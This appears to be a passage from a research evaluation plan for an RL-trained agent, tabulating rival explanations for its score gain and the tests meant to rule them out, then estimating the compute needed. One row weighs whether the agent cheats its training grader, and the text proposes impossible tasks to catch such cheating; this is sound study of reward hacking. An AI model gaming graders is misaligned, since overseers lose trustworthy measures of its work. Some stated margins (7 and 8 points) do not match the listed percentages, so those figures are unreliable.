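| The base model had a poor prompt or setup | Base model with its best prompt, against trained agent | 30% and 62% | Ruled out, as far as the prompt search was thorough |
| Any reward would have drawn out the gain | Random reward, against real reward | 38% and 62% | Ruled out as the full explanation |
| The agent cheats | Trained agent's score from the training grader, against the hidden check | 66% and 62% | Ruled out as the main cause, unless both graders share a flaw |
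| The agent remembers particular tasks | Base model against trained agent on newly generated tasks | 30% and 62% | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The agent has fitted itself to the office | Random reward against real reward in other environments | 29% and 33% | Not ruled out, because the margin is 7 points |
| The agent uses old abilities more reliably | Base model's extra attempts at 40 tasks | 34 solved | Not ruled out, and likely for most tasks |
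| The agent gave up older abilities | Random reward against real reward on the retention tasks | 54% and 45% | Supported, because the margin is 8 points |

The team could add impossible tasks to detect cheating that both graders miss. It should also plot each run's validation scores separately. If three runs rose steadily and two collapsed after step 200, the average could look like a plateau.

This plan needs about 93,000 test attempts, roughly a quarter of the 384,000 rollouts in the ten training runs. More than two thirds of the test attempts are samples from the base model, and a team with less computing power could skip these if it doesn't claim that the agent has a new ability. A team that claims the agent improved by writing its own tasks needs five more runs with the same budget in which people supply the tasks.
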